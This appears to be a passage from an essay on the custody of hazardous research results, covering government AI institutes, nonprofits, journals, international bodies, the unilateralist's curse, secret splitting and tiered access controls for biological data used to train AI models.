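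Two government institutes, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, and the UK AI Security Institute, could provide some of the missing outside judgment. Both test advanced models, sometimes before release. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI said they had let the institutes attack unreleased versions of their safeguards and given them private information about how the safeguards worked. By May 2026 both institutes had published their own evaluations, within about four weeks of each other, according to the newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026).

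This access is limited because an institute that tests a model sees how it performs on the institute's tasks, but doesn't automatically see what the company's researchers have discovered with it. VandeHei reports that the companies did tell CAISI and the NSA about their progress on cryptography. A June 2026 executive order set up a classified process for measuring models' hacking ability, but CAISI only advises on it, and the order disclaims any compulsory licensing, as a later issue of *Policy Pulse* explained. In practice the government may be stricter. VandeHei writes that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models, and compares the NSA's role to "a secret regulatory regime". If that is accurate, officials are checking the companies in a way the public can't review.

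### Nonprofits and journals

A vetted nonprofit has much less reason to misuse knowledge of an attack. IBBIS, which controls access to the data on redesigned toxins, has no army and no model to sell, and its endowment should keep it running longer than an ordinary research grant would. It can give the data to people who write screening software, but it can't make a DNA company install the software. A nonprofit is therefore better suited to holding data that specialists need to consult than a discovery that would take new laws or billions of dollars to address. Its security is also likely to be weaker than the NSA's, and it often answers to its donors.

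Journals have little control over who holds results. *Science* and *Nature* could delay the H5N1 papers, but Fouchier and Kawaoka still had the data and the viruses. A journal can only publish, cut or reject a paper, and researchers can submit a rejected paper to another journal. Editors also send manuscripts to outside reviewers, which helps catch errors but makes secrets harder to keep. Journals are useful as a last check before publication, but someone else has to secure whatever they decline to print.

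### An international holder

The most ambitious proposal for international custody was an American plan that Bernard Baruch presented to the United Nations in 1946. It called for an Atomic Development Authority that would own or manage all nuclear activity dangerous to world security and be the only body allowed to research atomic explosives. The reasoning was that inspectors can recognize a secret weapons program only if they know at least as much as the people running it. The United States would share its knowledge in stages and give up its bombs once the system worked. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs banned first and refused to give up its veto over punishments, and the plan failed.

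Recent proposals are more modest. A task force of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American research organization, recommended expanding the VEP internationally, according to OODA Loop. *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* also calls for international coordination, and would include software makers, the operators of essential services and emergency responders. An international body of this kind could be accountable. If ten countries rely on the same software and one country's spies find a flaw in it, the other nine have good reason to insist on repairing it.

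But each of the ten holders would learn about the flaw before the patch was ready, and any of them could use it or have it stolen. If each holder has an independent 2% chance of leaking a secret in any year, the chance of a leak within ten years is about 18% with one holder and about 87% with ten. An international body is therefore much better suited to flaws that take weeks to repair than to attacks that may have no remedy for decades.

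Governments can also share results without sharing control over them. Martin reported that in December, Britain's cybersecurity agency could confirm the American warning but left questions about the secrecy to the NSA. The public got a second opinion, although Britain had no say in the secrecy. This arrangement is easier to negotiate than Baruch's authority, but it works only between governments that already trust each other, and the most dangerous suspicions are between governments that don't.

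### When any holder can publish

Adding holders raises the risk even if nobody is careless or malicious. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group whose members all want what is best for everyone, and any of whom can act alone. Suppose five people hold a result that would do more harm than good if it came out. Each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly concluding that publication would help. The chance that all five get it right is 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or 59%, so there is a 41% chance that at least one of them publishes. With N holders who each have a chance p of making this mistake, the probability is

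1 − (1 − p)<sup>N</sup>

When any member of a group can act alone, the most optimistic member decides for everyone, however good the group's average judgment is. This resembles the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who has overestimated the prize the most. One of the paper's historical examples is the hydrogen bomb article in *The Progressive*, which published a secret that perhaps four governments had known and kept.

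One of the three remedies Bostrom and colleagues suggest is for the holders to share their evidence and reasoning, in the hope of agreeing. This may be impossible with an information hazard, because explaining the problem to the other holders can spread the dangerous information. Holders who have heard the same facts may also still disagree.

If the holders can't talk to each other, each can still allow for the curse privately. A holder's decision to publish makes a difference only if everyone else has decided not to, so each should ask how good publication would look if all the others had judged it a mistake. In one of the paper's worked examples, a sole holder should publish whenever the estimated benefit is above zero, but if there are four holders, each should publish only if the estimated benefit is at least as large as the typical error in such estimates.

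The third remedy is to go along with the group's decision while still disagreeing with it, for example by obeying a law, following a professional custom or taking a majority vote. In the example with five holders, a majority would publish wrongly only if three or more made the same mistake. The chance of that is under 1% if their mistakes are independent, but five analysts trained in the same agency might all make the same one. The paper mentions that scientific journals agreed to screen papers for dangerous content after two controversial virus studies in the early 2000s, and that American microbiologists paused recombinant DNA research in 1974 until they could agree on rules. National laws help less, because the country most optimistic about a technology can allow it.

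Deferring to a group can also suppress a warning that people need. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history that revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going. Most people with access to the papers presumably thought he shouldn't, so a vote among them would have kept the papers secret. Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly favor conformity, and *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* takes this concession as a reason to think that acting alone usually helps. But Bostrom and colleagues also argue that people may remember the mavericks who were right better than the ones who did damage, and that earlier scholars may have been so deferential that a bias toward acting alone helped them. Scientists now win prizes for being first and original, so they may need more restraint than their predecessors did.

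Who gets to vote matters as much as whether a vote is held. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that including outsiders might have produced a majority in favor of Ellsberg's leak. A vote on the December weaknesses among people with clearances would leave out nearly everyone whose messages are at risk. Requiring unanimity would be worse, because it reverses the unilateralist's curse by letting any one holder block a warning. If each of five holders independently has a 10% chance of wrongly blocking a useful warning, the warning has a 41% chance of being blocked.

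Deferring to others is easier to defend for the working details of an attack than for the fact that a danger exists. A holder who withholds the details can usually publish them later, but can't take them back once they are out. An insider who believes that colleagues are hiding a danger needs someone outside the group to tell, such as a legislative committee with clearances, because otherwise the only choices are to keep quiet or go to the press.

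### Splitting a result

Several institutions can share custody of a result so that none of them can read it alone. In 1979 Adi Shamir published a way to divide a secret number among several people. The simplest version uses a straight line on a graph. The secret is the height at which the line crosses the vertical axis, and each person gets a different point elsewhere on the line. Any two people can draw the line and read off the secret. One person alone learns nothing, because lines through a single point can cross the axis at any height. Using a curve that takes three points to determine makes it necessary for three people to cooperate.

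The holders of a dangerous file can encrypt it and split the key into shares kept by different institutions. Suppose each of five institutions has an independent 10% chance of leaking whatever it holds. A file kept by one of them has a 10% chance of getting out, and copies kept by all five have a 41% chance. If recovering the key takes three of the five shares, the chance falls to just under 1%. Splitting the key also protects against loss. If each institution has an independent 10% chance of losing its share, enough shares will survive to recover the key more than 99% of the time, whereas a single holder would lose it one time in ten.

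Splitting the file this way is safer than ordinary compartmentalization, because no share reveals anything on its own. It also reduces the temptation to use the results in an attack. If a government, a company and a nonprofit each held one of three shares and all three were needed, the government couldn't secretly use the results as a weapon. But it might order the other two to hand over their shares, so at least one holder should be in another country. Requiring all three shares would also let any holder block a legitimate use, and the file would be lost if any holder lost its share.

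Splitting protects a stored file but not what people remember. The discoverers still know roughly what they did, and anyone who reassembles the file to build a defense then has all of it. Splitting therefore works best for evidence that people rarely need, such as the full record behind a published conclusion. Data that specialists consult every week are better kept by one well-guarded holder, since reassembling them each time would be a nuisance.

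### Keeping no record

Researchers can also destroy the result or never write it down, so that there is no file for anyone to steal and turn into a weapon. But then other people can't check the result or use it to build a defense, and if officials later doubt the conclusion, someone may have to repeat the dangerous work.

The physicist Joseph Rotblat tried silence in 1939, according to Bostrom and colleagues. He realized that splitting uranium could start a chain reaction and cause an enormous explosion, and at first he resolved to tell nobody. He assumed that other scientists were doing similar experiments, and he was right. When war broke out he feared that Germany was working on a bomb, so he told colleagues, which set off the British bomb project. Having no record hadn't left the secret without a holder. It had left Rotblat as the holder, with nobody to consult and no rule about when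 to speak. (He later left the American bomb project, having decided that he had overestimated the German threat.)

Destroying only part of a record is often more sensible. A company that has tested whether its model helps people plan attacks could keep the scores and the grading rules but delete the plans. It could not have the plans graded again, so it should let an outside reviewer see them before deleting them.

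### Grading biological data

Strict custody is expensive, and most research doesn't need it. In February 2026, the *Science* article *Biological data governance in an age of AI* proposed limiting access to a narrow set of data that might help AI models design more dangerous pathogens. Most biological data would stay open, according to Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026).

*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) sets out five levels of control for biological data. Level 0 contains the vast majority of the data and has no restrictions. The higher levels cover data from which an AI model could learn increasingly dangerous things, from the general patterns of viruses at level 1 to changes that make potential pandemic viruses more dangerous at level 4. At level 1, the people running a database would manage access and log who uses it. Level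 2 would require users to prove their identities, level 3 would require approval for each use, and level 4 would add screening in advance.

Data in the top two levels would stay inside a secure computer system. Scientists would send in their programs, and staff would check the results before releasing them. Some medical databases, including OpenSAFELY in England, already let researchers study patients' records this way. A model trained on the most hazardous data would have to stay inside too, since a copy could contain much of what the model had learned. This arrangement largely avoids the problem IBBIS has with approved users, who keep their copies of the data. But training a large model inside such a system takes a lot of secure computing power, and Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to pay for a shared system that small laboratories could use.

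Early evidence that withholding data works is promising. When developers left viral data out of the training of two biological models, the models did worse on tasks involving viruses. Retraining one of them on viral data improved it again, which suggests that the data matter and that anyone who has them can undo the precaution. The approach is weakest in assuming that the most dangerous abilities require the most sensitive data. Some models already predict viral fitness from genetic sequences alone. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that the levels will need revising if models can generalize well enough from ordinary data.

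They would have an independent Pathogen Data Board write the rules, with experts in AI, biology, security, law and ethics. They want it to be independent because NIH has often both paid for research and overseen it. They also want the board to be neutral, with rules clear enough that two committees would classify the same data alike, guaranteed deadlines, and a way to appeal. The rules would bind all scientists, whereas the government's 2026 ban on risky pathogen research covers only federal funding. The rules would apply only to new data, because nobody can withdraw what is already public. Other countries would need similar rules, or scientists would produce and post the data wherever the rules were weakest.

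The plan would end restrictions on data about a pathogen if it were causing a serious epidemic, because scientists everywhere would need the data to develop tests and vaccines. Someone would need the authority to lift the restrictions within days, before a committee could hold its usual review. The decision would be permanent, since thousands of people would still have copies of the data after the epidemic ended.
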